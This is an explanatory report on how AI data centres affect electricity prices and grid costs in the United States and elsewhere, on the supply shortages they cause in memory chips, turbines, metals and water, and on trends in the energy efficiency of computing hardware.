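Data centres' effect on prices can be easier to see at a single point on the grid. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California studied these points, called nodes, which each have their own wholesale price. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers*, the part of the price that reflects crowded lines rose by $2.30 per MWh in the year after a node's first data centre opened. The average rise across all openings was $1.45 per MWh.

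Olivier Darmouni, Clemens Lehner and Yuqi Zhang looked further ahead, to 2035, using plans for about 113 GW of American data centres. HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026) summarises their results. If nobody builds new power stations, wholesale electricity prices rise by 20–40% in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas. Yet the rest of the economy loses only about $20 billion of output a year, or 0.07% of GDP, because electricity makes up about 2% of production costs. Power generators earn an extra $60 billion a year and fuel suppliers an extra $20 billion.

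In the model, building enough local supply costs $300 billion to $800 billion and nearly eliminates the loss. Choosing renewables over gas hardly changes the average price, because an existing fossil-fuel plant often still sets it. But renewables protect other customers if gas prices rise.

### Retail prices

Watten and colleagues studied what households paid. A simple comparison between states would mislead, because developers look for places where they expect electricity to stay cheap. Data centres would then be more common in states with low prices even if they had no effect on those prices.

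To get around this, the economists used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects where data centres go but has no other link to today's electricity prices. They chose the miles of interstate highway the US government planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow the highways, and data centres follow the cables. Highways also brought people and businesses, so the economists controlled for each state's population and GDP.

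One study reports that a doubling of data-centre capacity cut residential electricity prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4% to 12.1%. This slightly overstates the result, because the equation relates logarithms and its coefficient of −0.035 implies a fall of about 2.4% when capacity doubles. The effect was half as large for 2019 to 2024 alone.

The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction. The 1947 highway plan never changes, so it can't explain price changes within a state, and the economists had to compare states in the same region instead. If states with more planned highway have cheaper power for some other reason, such as more land for power stations, this method would wrongly attribute the lower prices to data centres. An ordinary regression that compares each state with itself over time gives a fall of only about 0.2% per doubling,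 and a test of short-run changes shows no effect. There is good evidence that data centres did not raise average household prices before 2025, but weaker evidence that they lowered them by much.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found a similar pattern, in which states where demand grew tended to have smaller price increases. They did not claim to show cause. Shipley Energy, an energy supplier, cites their example of North Dakota, which had spare power. Demand there grew by almost 40% while prices fell by about 3 cents per kWh after inflation. In their 2026 update, the researchers call the overall relationship mixed and uncertain.

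In *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, Storrow (2026) reports the laboratory's finding that American retail electricity prices rose 2.5% more than inflation in 2025. He suggests that year may have been a turning point, when data centres began to outpace some regional grids. Residential prices in Virginia rose at about the average rate until 2024 despite the state's data centres, but Fortune (2026) puts the latest one-year increase there at more than 13%.

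In a study covering 2020 to 2025, Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, matched 385 data centres with 42 utilities and estimated what prices would have been without the new sites. According to Market Business News, data centres added $1.70 per MWh to residential prices and $5.40 to industrial prices. An average American home would pay about $18 more a year. The increases made up only 4% of the rise in residential prices at those utilities and 15% of the rise in industrial prices.

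Prices rose after the opening of colocation centres, which rent space to many businesses, but the researchers found no clear rise after openings by the largest technology companies. The spillover to households was also smaller where the utility already had experience with large industrial customers. The working paper is preliminary and its sample is small for so many comparisons, but the pattern suggests that prices depend on contracts and planning as well as on how much electricity the centres use.

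Other causes accounted for the remaining 96% of the residential increase. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, lists stronger and larger grids, disaster recovery, fuel prices and government mandates. In California, average prices rose nearly 40% from 2021 to 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, according to Watten and colleagues. Google's charitable arm supported the review, as T&D World notes, but independent work also finds that data centres contributed fairly little to past retail price increases.

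### Grid costs

Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied who caused the recent spending on transmission lines and who paid for it. Their study, published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026, covered four large American grids from 2020 to 2025 and used data on about 4,000 existing and proposed data centres. Yearly spending on these grids rose from $2 billion to $34.2 billion, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*. Data centres were responsible for $8.25 billion of the 2025 total. Kantra reports in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* that they paid $3.12 billion, or 38% of that amount.

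Households caused just under $3.5 billion of the spending but were billed more than $16 billion. Data centres can explain less than half of that gap, because they paid $5.13 billion less than they caused. Even if they had paid that amount and all of it had gone towards lowering household bills, households would still have paid about $7 billion more than they caused. If the published totals are complete, the remaining customers, such as factories and offices, caused about $22 billion of spending and paid about $15 billion.

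The mismatch comes from formulas that divide new costs according to past consumption. A data centre that hasn't opened yet has no past consumption, so existing customers pay for the lines it will use. Residents of New Jersey and Pennsylvania also help pay for lines that serve Virginia's data centres.

News reports disagree about the study's finding on rural homes. CBS News reports cost increases as much as 76% larger than those in cities. Kantra applies the 76% to a different measure, the proportion of homes where energy bills take up over 6% of income. The increase in that proportion was 76% larger in rural areas than in cities.

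The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills* counts only the equipment that connects large customers to the existing transmission network. That equipment cost $4.3 billion in seven eastern and midwestern states in 2024, and utilities spread the cost over all customers. Many individual connections cost $25 million to $100 million. These costs are the easiest to assign because each connection serves a single customer.

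#### A forecast for Texas

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 data centres announced in Texas, which would draw 38.9 GW by 2030. It finds the cheapest mix of new power plants, batteries and lines to serve the data centres, then traces how grid costs and wholesale prices would together affect household bills from May to October, when demand is highest.

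In the main case, residential prices rise by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $15 a month for a home with average American electricity use. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for 32%. With weather from other recent years, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh.

How much power the grid can supply depends heavily on where the data centres are. Without new infrastructure, 5 GW of data centres in Houston would leave 34.5 GWh of demand unmet in a season. The same 5 GW at Childress, where the lines can carry little extra power, would leave more than 500 times as much. If companies can build gas plants beside the data centres, household prices rise by only 0.92 cents, mostly because wholesale prices rise less.

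Household electricity bills could still rise noticeably even if developers cancel most of the announced projects. If they build only a quarter of the announced capacity, the wholesale part of the increase is 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents if they build all of it. These figures come from one model and one year's weather.

### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM operates the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Besides buying energy, it holds capacity auctions that pay power plants to be available at times of peak demand. Owners offer their plants for a future year, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity for the forecast peak plus a reserve. Every accepted plant receives the same price, set where supply meets demand. When plants are scarce, a small increase in forecast demand can raise the payment to every accepted plant.

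The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the prices since the shortage began:

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (price cap) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (price cap) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (price cap) |

In the latest auction, PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity at $325 per MW per day, which comes to $16.4 billion for the year. PJM (2026) notes that customers won't pay all of that at the auction price, because some suppliers own plants or have separate contracts. For a household that draws 3 kW at the peak and whose supplier has neither, the yearly capacity cost would rise from about $32 to $356.

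PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated what the auctions would have cost without data centres. BTW Media reports that the monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's total, or 38%, to data centres. Over the last four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total to them, or 46%.

Most of this money is for data centres that did not exist when the auctions took place. Utility Dive reports that in the December 2025 auction, the monitor linked $6.5 billion to data centres, including $6.2 billion for sites that developers had yet to build. Over three auctions, forecast growth accounted for $21.3 billion. Duplicate and speculative requests for power can therefore cost households money years before anyone knows which projects are real.

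Subtracting the $6.3 billion that the monitor attributes to data centres from the cost of the latest auction leaves $10.1 billion, which implies a price of at least $200 per megawatt-day unless PJM had bought more capacity. That is still about seven times the 2024/25 price of $28.92, so other causes of scarcity mattered too. Re-running an auction also means assuming that the same plants would have bid, although some might have closed if nobody had expected data centres to need them. On the other hand, the monitor's result leaves out part of the effect, because the price caps kept prices below the level the shortage would have produced.

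High prices have attracted few new plants so far. Shipley Energy reports that only 525 MW of new generation and upgrades won contracts in the latest auction, and that PJM ended up 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. According to the New Jersey report, investors hesitate because they can't tell how much data-centre demand will appear and because PJM keeps considering large changes to the market. Manufacturers of large gas turbines are also taking orders four to five years ahead. For now, much of the extra money therefore goes to existing plants.

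Supply responded faster in the neighbouring Midcontinent market, MISO. The price of summer capacity reached a record $666.50 per megawatt-day for 2025/26. A year later, companies offered 3.4% more capacity, mostly solar, and the annual average price fell from more than $210 to between $116 and $126.

PJM's next auction is due in December, according to the American Public Power Association. It is the last of the four that the current cap covers.

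### Why the studies disagree

The results look less contradictory in a common unit, so the table converts them to cents per kWh, using the 2025 average residential price of 17.3 cents. It includes ConsumerAffairs' *How much are data centers affecting your electric bill?*, which projects that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could add about 8% to the average American bill by 2030, and more than 25% in central and northern Virginia.

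| Estimate | Place and period | Rough effect on household price (cents per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2015–2024 | −0.4 for each doubling of capacity |
| Rana and colleagues, in Market Business News | 42 US utilities, 2020–2025 | +0.17 |
| Kay and colleagues | United States, by 2025 | +0.6, if half of the wholesale rise reaches bills |
| Projection in ConsumerAffairs | United States, 2030 | +1.4 |
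| Zhou and colleagues | Texas in summer, 2030 | +1.64 |

The studies disagree partly because they used different prices. Kay and colleagues calculated wholesale prices, which include the effect of running more expensive power plants but not the benefit of sharing the cost of wires. Watten and colleagues used retail prices, which include both. Wholesale prices could rise by 6.9% while retail prices fell slightly if data centres paid enough of the existing fixed costs.

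The period studied matters more, because most of the data behind the reported fall come from years when American demand was flat and many grids had spare capacity. The estimates that show a rise rely more on data from 2025 or on forecasts, and so reflect a period when turbines, transformers and grid connections are scarce. Watten and colleagues warn that such shortages could reverse their result, and so could building infrastructure for data centres that never open.

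National averages also don't show where bills rise most. Northern Virginia's wholesale price increase is more than twice the national one, while the Cornell researchers found no significant increase in New York, which has few data centres. The grid costs that the Cornell researchers measured could also be divided unfairly, even in a state where the average bill had fallen.

Taken together, the studies suggest that data centres had a small effect on American household bills until about 2024. They now raise bills where power is short, and will probably raise them further before 2030 unless supply catches up.

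### Who pays

Utilities usually sort customers into groups and divide their costs by formula. A group that uses 20% of the energy pays 20% of the energy costs, as Fortune explains, but its share of many grid costs depends on how much it uses when demand peaks. If a data centre switches to its own generators for that hour, it can avoid much of the charge while using the lines for the rest of the year. This is fair to the extent that it lowers the peak the grid must serve, but unfair if the utility has already built the lines for the data centre's full load.

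Zhou and colleagues tested an extreme case for Texas by leaving data centres out of the formula for sharing transmission costs. Household prices then rose by 1.87 cents instead of 1.64. That 0.23-cent difference is smaller than the saving from building gas plants beside the data centres.

Several states have written separate rules for very large customers. Since July 2025, new data centres above 25 MW that connect to AEP Ohio, a utility, must pay for up to 12 years for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. A company that reserves 100 MW and uses 40 MW still pays for 85 MW. The rule protects other customers if a project fails and makes it costly for developers to reserve power they may not need. Virginia has created a separate class, starting in 2027, for customers that require 25 MW or more from the utility Dominion Energy.

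Such rules can quickly move money between groups of customers. In July 2026, Oregon's regulators approved new rates for Portland General Electric that raised data centres' prices by an average of 29% and cut residential prices by 1.3%. The residential cut is small because the gain is spread across many more bills.

Even with special contracts, the effect on other customers' bills is uncertain. Georgia Power expects its contracts with large customers to save other customers about $950 million a year from 2029. Staff at the state commission warned that the power stations for those customers could instead add about $20 a month to residential bills. Both estimates depend on how many data centres are built and how much electricity they buy.

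The federal government has relied mostly on promises. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment to pay for the new power generation and grid upgrades that their data centres need. In July, the White House extended the pledge to governors, utilities and developers. A House committee voted 52–0 for a bill that would require state regulators only to consider ways of making data centres pay their own costs.

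The pledge addresses the costs that the Cornell researchers measured, though Kury (2026), in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay*, notes that nobody has settled how to calculate a fair share, because a new line may serve a data centre, a housing estate and a wind farm at once. Paying for grid upgrades also doesn't stop data centres from raising wholesale prices, which account for about two thirds of the increase in the Texas model. The promise to pay for generation could prevent that rise, but only if the new plants start running at about the same time as the data centres. PJM's monitor wants to make that a condition. New data centres would either bring their own generation or have PJM buy capacity for them separately under 15-year contracts.

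### Who waits

Regulators can also decide who gets electricity first. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered the state's regulators and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection. Texas paused new data-centre connections until the audit is complete. Customers had asked for more than 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's record peak demand, set that July, was 91 GW.

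The pause reverses what happened in West London, where new homes had to wait because data centres had applied first. It delays genuine projects as well as speculative ones, and gives developers a reason to build their own power supply. PJM offers a faster route to a connection to developers who bring their own generation.

Outside the United States, the same arguments apply to different tariffs. In *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend*, Boswall estimates that growth in British data centres from 1.6 GW to 6 GW by 2030 would lower the average transmission charge by £3.54 per MWh, because a fixed total cost would be spread over more sales. His figure of 45 TWh a year for the extra demand looks high, since 4.4 GW running constantly would use about 39 TWh, unless cooling and other overheads are additional. The estimate also assumes that data centres don't increase the fixed total themselves, which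 is hard to reconcile with the upgrades that West London needs.

Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity. According to the London School of Economics, new data centres there can join the grid only if they provide storage or power plants that respond to the grid operator's requests, and get at least 80% of their annual demand from renewable sources in Ireland. The 80% rule adds clean energy over a year, but a data centre could meet it and still draw its full load from the grid on a windless winter evening, when homes need the same power. The storage and power plants are meant to cover those periods.

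## Supply-chain data: chips, metals, equipment and water

Data centres also need goods that other people are trying to buy, and these run short for different reasons. Memory chips and gas turbines are scarce because factories can't make them fast enough, and new capacity takes years to build. The supply of a metal depends on how much ore miners extract, who refines it and whether governments let it cross borders. Shortages of water and land are local. So far, people have felt the shortage of memory chips the most.

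### How AI takes memory from phones and computers

Phones and computers use DRAM memory for the data they are working on and NAND flash memory to store files. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. The main manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make HBM on the same production lines as ordinary DRAM (S&P Global, 2026) and earn more from HBM.

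A gigabyte of HBM also needs three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of conventional memory, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the IEA's full report on the subject. (Wafers are the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips.) If a factory that makes 100 units of conventional memory moves 30% of its wafers to HBM, it will make 70 units of conventional memory and 10 of HBM. Phone makers then lose three units for every one that AI companies gain.

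Each AI system also needs much more memory than before. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023, and Spencer and Singh expect more than 1,000 by 2027. The research firm Gartner forecast that servers of all kinds would take 38% of the world's DRAM in 2026 (Pant, 2026, *Forecast*).

The market research firm IDC (2025) calls this a "zero-sum game", because a wafer used for an Nvidia GPU's memory can't also supply a mid-range phone. Total supply can still grow, though, and IDC expected 16% more DRAM in 2026. Recent growth has been slower, with third-quarter shipments only about 4% higher than a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*.

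The memory chip shortage is due partly to AI demand and partly to manufacturers' decisions not to expand supply. William Keating, a semiconductor consultant, says in Dawn's *Memory chip crunch set to drive up smartphone prices* that memory makers had drastically cut spending on new capacity to avoid another price collapse like the last one, which cost them tens of billions of dollars. In June 2026, IDC (2026) still listed "deliberate supply discipline" as a cause, after AI demand.

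Even a small shortage can raise memory prices steeply, since phone makers can't leave the memory out and AI companies can afford to pay more. In March, Pant expected demand to exceed supply by 6.3% in 2026 and prices to rise by 125%. Prices rose much more than that. TechRadar reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier. Shipments grew only 4%, so the average price must have been about 4.5 times as high. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives almost the same increase for memory costs, about 350%.

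Large buyers can also offer terms that small ones can't match. According to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, suppliers now want contracts of up to five years, with 25% to 30% of the price paid in advance. W5 Technologies, an Arizona company that makes defence communications equipment, ordered servers months ahead. Days after hearing that they were on their way, it learned that the supplier had given them to a "more important order". It found replacements, which cost an extra $2,000 and required additional testing. Suppliers also withdrew from agreements with Framework, a small computer maker, which had to sell machines with less memory than customers had ordered.

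### Who goes without

In its December 2026 forecast, reported in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), IDC expects phone and computer sales to fall for two years in a row. The 2025 figures for phone prices and PC shipments in this table are calculated from IDC's percentage changes.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped (millions) | 1,270 | 1,090 | 953 |
| Average phone price | $455 | $586 | $682 |
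| PCs shipped (millions) | 296 | 255 | 227 |

The average price overstates how much more a buyer pays for the same phone, because it also rises when cheap models disappear. IDC assumes that the major brands will raise their prices by 10% to 30%. It expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That drop is larger than the drop for the whole market, so IDC must expect shipments of more expensive phones to grow slightly. Some of those will be models that used to sell for less than $200.

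Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory makes up so much of their cost. The Indian Express' *More expensive phones, PCs* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that memory would account for 43% of the cost of parts in phones under about $200. The very cheapest phones have almost no profit margin to absorb an increase. Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025, and IDC (2026) reports that shipments of these phones fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026.

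The people who go without are therefore mostly the poorest. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) reports that IDC expects phone shipments in 2027 to fall by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa but by only 3% in the United States, where more buyers choose expensive phones and pay in instalments. Unlike people who have never had a phone, those who already own a device can keep it for longer. Gartner expects consumers to use their PCs for 20% longer by the end of 2026, although older machines are harder to keep secure.

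In February, IDC (2026) expected phone shipments to fall by 12.9% in 2026 and then grow by 1.9% in 2027. By December, it expected them to fall by 14% in 2026 and by another 12.6% in 2027. Counterpoint forecasts a fall of only 6% in 2027, according to Bez Kabli. A fall in 2027 is fairly certain because memory makers have already committed much of their output, but its size is uncertain.

### When the memory shortage might end

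The IEA's estimate that the HBM shortage will last until at least the end of 2027 came from a 2025 IDC forecast. Spencer and Singh note that a new chip factory takes about two years to start production. IDC now expects no relief in memory supply before the second half of 2028, with the new capacity due that year going first to AI and other servers.

SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, gave investors a later date, saying he expected supply to fall short of demand through 2030. A seller benefits when customers believe this, because they sign longer contracts at higher prices. But SK Hynix has already sold all its DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029, which is better evidence than a forecast. Even so, some buyers may have reserved more than they need, as data-centre developers do with grid connections. The memory industry has also often gone from shortage to glut.

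These dates are compatible, since the IEA gave only a minimum. The end of 2027 now looks too early to expect relief for people buying phones and computers. The Hindustan Times cites a Counterpoint estimate that DRAM production capacity will grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, so some relief in 2028 is plausible unless AI demand absorbs all the new capacity. IDC expects the average PC price to fall by 2.3% in 2028 but stay above its 2025 level. A slowdown in AI might not help much. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that analysts expect no rebound in PC sales even if that happens.

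The memory shortage also limits how much electricity AI can use. According to Spencer and Singh, current HBM production is enough for at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. More memory factories would make phones cheaper but also let AI companies install more servers, which would compete with households for power.

### Gas turbines and transformers

Data centres buy a much smaller share of the world's gas turbines than of its memory. The IEA reports that worldwide turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, but that figure covers every kind of customer. Spencer and Singh put American orders at about 54 GW and say that other countries accounted for nearly 60% of the market, which implies a world total of about 130 GW. Around 10% of the American orders, or about 4% of the world total, were meant to power data centres directly.

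Utilities also order turbines because they expect to supply data centres. Another 24 GW of the American orders were in states where data centres use a lot of power or are growing fast. Utilities there would have ordered some of those turbines anyway, for new factories or electric heating. Even if all of them were counted as data-centre demand, data centres' share of world orders would be less than a quarter.

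Data centres probably account for a larger share of the growth in orders than of total orders. Orders outside the United States rose by a third, and data centres caused little of that rise except in a few countries such as Ireland and Malaysia. The world total rose by 70%, so American orders must have nearly tripled. But orders also rose sharply in American states with few data centres, so AI can't explain all of the American increase.

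The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW of turbines a year, so the orders from 2025 alone would take more than two years to fill. Waits have reached five years or more, and some buyers order early for fear of waiting even longer. GE Vernova plans to expand from 20 GW a year in mid-2026 to 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens Energy from 17 GW in 2024 to 30 GW by 2028–30, both in existing factories. Like the memory makers, turbine companies have been through a long period of weak orders and don't want to be left with idle plants.

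A data centre that builds its own gas plant avoids waiting for a grid connection but lengthens the queue for turbines. Turbines break down and need maintenance. A grid can cover for one with its many other power stations, but a data centre on its own needs spare turbines. Spencer and Singh calculate that a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines to match the reliability of the grid. Utilities could otherwise have used the spare turbines to supply everyone.

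Buyers wait two to three years for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. Data centres need them, and so do housing estates, factories, wind farms and utilities replacing old equipment. Manufacturers are short of skilled workers and of grain-oriented steel, which is used in transformer cores. AI's share of transformers is hard to estimate because utilities buy many of those that serve data centres and use them for other customers too.

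### Metals and helium

Data centres use copper mainly in cables, busbars and transformers. If each megawatt of new capacity took 30 tonnes and companies added 25 GW a year, the most that current HBM production allows, they would need 750,000 tonnes of copper a year. That is just under 3% of the roughly 27 million tonnes of refined copper the world uses annually. The 30-tonne figure is an assumption and excludes new power lines, but even at twice that amount, data centres would use little copper compared with construction, ordinary grids and vehicles.

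The world produces only hundreds of tonnes of gallium a year, so a 50-tonne purchase that would hardly affect the copper market would matter a great deal. Manufacturers use gallium in power electronics, the components that convert and control electricity, and data centres need more of these as each rack draws more power. Phone chargers and LED lights also use gallium. Supply is limited less by the ore than by the refineries that recover gallium as a by-product of processing aluminium ore, almost all of which are in China.

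Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets, including those in hard drives and cooling fans. Electric cars, wind turbines and industrial motors need much larger magnets, so data centres are unlikely to be among the main buyers. China dominates the refining of rare earths. A government that restricts exports can cause a shortage even when there is plenty of ore in the ground. The IEA reports that trade restrictions have already targeted the minerals needed for advanced power electronics.

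Concentrated production also caused the helium shortage of 2026. Spencer and Singh report that Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced chips, had been getting more than half of their helium from Gulf suppliers. Chipmakers kept production going by using stockpiles and contracts with suppliers in other regions. Both options favour large buyers, as advance payments do in the memory market.

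### Water and land

Reports about data centres' water use often confuse withdrawal with consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a river, an aquifer or the public supply. Consumption is the part that doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Many data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. They also regularly drain some of the remaining water because minerals build up in it. The drained water counts as withdrawal but not consumption if it goes back to the river after treatment.

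The heat a data centre produces sets a rough upper limit on how much water its cooling consumes. Nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, and evaporating about 1.5 litres of water removes one kilowatt-hour of that heat. A site drawing a constant 100 MW would consume up to 3.6 million litres a day, as much as 24,000 people use at home at 150 litres each. Sites often use less because cool air can remove some of the heat. Others use sealed cooling systems, which consume very little water but usually need more electricity for chillers and fans.

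Generating that electricity can consume more water than cooling the servers. A nuclear or coal plant turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity and must get rid of most of the rest. A nuclear plant with cooling towers could evaporate up to about three litres for each kilowatt-hour it supplies, twice the maximum for the data centre itself. A plant that passes river water through once and returns it warmer withdraws far more but consumes much less. Wind turbines and solar panels need almost no water to run. A data centre that switches to sealed cooling can therefore save water locally while a power station elsewhere uses more.

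The amounts of water are small on a world scale. Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. If they had removed all their heat by evaporation, they would have consumed about 0.73 cubic kilometres of water on site. That is less than 0.02% of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water that people withdraw each year, mostly for farming.

Company totals for water use can hide local shortages. A company with sites on several continents may report a worldwide figure that looks modest beside farming, even if one site takes a large part of a small town's supply. The site's demand on the hottest days matters more to the town, because cooling demand is highest then and residents also use the most water. The pipes and treatment works have to handle that peak, even if the yearly total is easy to supply. Using treated wastewater can reduce the competition where nobody else wants it.

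Data centres take up little land. If a 1 GW campus covered 4 square kilometres, the world's 120 GW of capacity would cover 480 square kilometres, less than a third of Greater London. But developers want land near power lines, fibre-optic cables and cities, where people also want homes. Spencer and Singh report that local concerns, including about the environment and energy bills, blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

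### Making, keeping and scrapping the hardware

Running AI hardware seems to take much more energy than making it. Kolasi and Damiani estimate that making chips takes about a sixth as much energy as the primary energy used to generate AI's electricity in data centres. Their supply-chain figures are rough. The fraction would be larger for a chip that companies replaced early or left idle, because making a chip takes the same energy however much it is used.

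Better chips usually need less material for each task. Suppose a new system has seven times the memory of an old one, about the growth Spencer and Singh report between 2023 and 2027, and does ten times as many tasks. Each task then needs 30% less memory, but total memory use still rises if the number of tasks grows by more than about 43%. AI companies have been buying more systems as well as better ones, so AI's total demand for memory has risen enough to push other buyers out, despite any savings per task.

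Using accelerators for longer spreads their materials over more years, but a shortage of electricity encourages operators to replace them sooner. An operator that can't get a larger grid connection can still do more computing by replacing working accelerators with more efficient ones. This saves electricity per task but uses more wafers and metal. If someone else keeps using the old chips, total electricity use may not fall.

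Retired AI hardware does little to relieve the memory shortage. Manufacturers bond HBM into the same package as the processor, so nobody can reuse it in a phone. Ordinary server memory is easier to reuse, and high prices have created a market for it. The head of the Finnish phone maker Jolla told the Hindustan Times that some brokers mix used parts, worth about half as much as new ones, into batches they sell as new. Recyclers can recover copper and gold from old circuit boards, but turning the silicon back into memory would take as much scarce factory time as making a new chip.

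## Measured trends in the energy efficiency of computing

Leading AI chips do about 40% more computation per unit of energy every year. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task falls at least tenfold each year, which is much faster because software has improved as well as chips. Heavier uses such as agents counteract both gains by requiring more computation.

### Chips

In 2011 Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues reported that the number of computations a machine could do per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years from the 1940s to 2009, a growth rate of 55% a year. Engineers call this Koomey's law. Koomey later found that after 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years, which lowered the growth rate to 30% a year.

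The slowdown had a physical cause. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effect of shrinking every dimension of a transistor by a factor of k and lowering its voltage by the same factor. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of k and the square of the voltage by k², so the energy per switch falls by k³. The smaller transistor can also switch k times as fast, so its power falls by k², the same factor as its area. Manufacturers could therefore double the number of transistors on a chip and run them faster without using more power.

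Dennard scaling ended around 2005. Transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size. At a fixed voltage, the energy per switch falls only in proportion to the transistor's linear dimensions. A typical chip generation shrinks those dimensions by a factor of 1.4, so the saving per switch drops from 64% to 29%. Twice as many transistors running at the old speed then draw 1.4 times the power.

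The energy efficiency of AI chips has risen faster than the 30% a year that Koomey found for computers after 2000, partly because designers build them for a narrow range of calculations. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts Nvidia's H100 at up to 1.4 trillion operations per joule and Meta's MTIA chip at up to 2.1 trillion, both using 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's specifications for the B200, one of the main AI chips of 2025, imply about 2.25 trillion. That is about 7% better than Meta's chip and 60% better than the H100, announced two years earlier, which is a gain of about 26% a year over the H100.

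Manufacturers advertise much larger gains, mainly because newer chips can work with less precise numbers. Multiplying two numbers by hand takes one small multiplication for every pair of digits, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the work to a quarter. Circuits that multiply binary numbers behave similarly, and shorter numbers also take less energy to move between memory and processor. The B200 can do about 9 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, 6.4 times the H100's 16-bit figure. The better chip accounts for a factor of 1.6 and the shorter numbers for a factor of 4.

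A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, so engineers have to check that a model still gives good answers and keep some calculations in a more precise format. The energy savings from using fewer bits will also run out soon, because two more halvings would leave a single bit. But chips are still far from the physical limits on computation.

Efficiency improves more slowly when chips are compared in the same number format. Nvidia advertises 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in training for its 2026 Rubin chip, and press reports put the chip's power at 1.8 to 2.3 kW. These figures imply 15 to 19 trillion operations per joule, an improvement of 30% to 47% a year over the two years since the B200.

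Google's chips have improved faster. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that Google's Ironwood chip is 30 times as energy-efficient as the first such chip it offered to the public. The two chips came out about seven years apart, so efficiency rose by an average of 63% a year. If switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers accounts for a factor of two, the remaining gain averages 47% a year.

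Figures for whole companies also fit an efficiency gain of about 40% a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so its computing power per watt rose by about a third each year. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's data centres deliver more than six times as much computing power per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier, an average gain of at least 43% a year.

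### Cooling, power delivery and idle machines

Data centres have greatly reduced their energy overhead, but the best sites can reduce it little further. In surveys by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, the average overhead ratio (PUE) fell from about 2.5 in 2007 to about 1.65 in 2013, or 7% a year, and has hardly changed since. Google's average is 1.09, so even perfect cooling and power delivery would save only 8% of the electricity its data centres use.

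Data centres' electricity use hardly grew in the 2010s. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, attributes much of that to companies moving their work from inefficient server rooms to large, well-run cloud data centres. The main AI companies started in such data centres, so they can't make the same saving, which matters for forecasts of a repeat of the 2010s. Mytton expects future gains to come from better chips, smaller models and keeping machines busier.

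An idle server counts as computing equipment in the PUE calculation, so a site can score very well while many of its machines are idle. The machines Google keeps in reserve for surges in demand and breakdowns account for about 10% of the energy behind a typical chatbot prompt. The ordinary processors and memory that support the accelerators use another 25%. Accelerators use 58%, so doubling their efficiency would cut the energy per prompt by only 29% if nothing else changed. That saving may be smaller for agents if they rely more on ordinary processors. Mytton notes that Amazon, which sells computing on ordinary processors, says agents are driving "massive CPU demand" as well as demand for accelerators.

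### Software and the energy of a chatbot's reply

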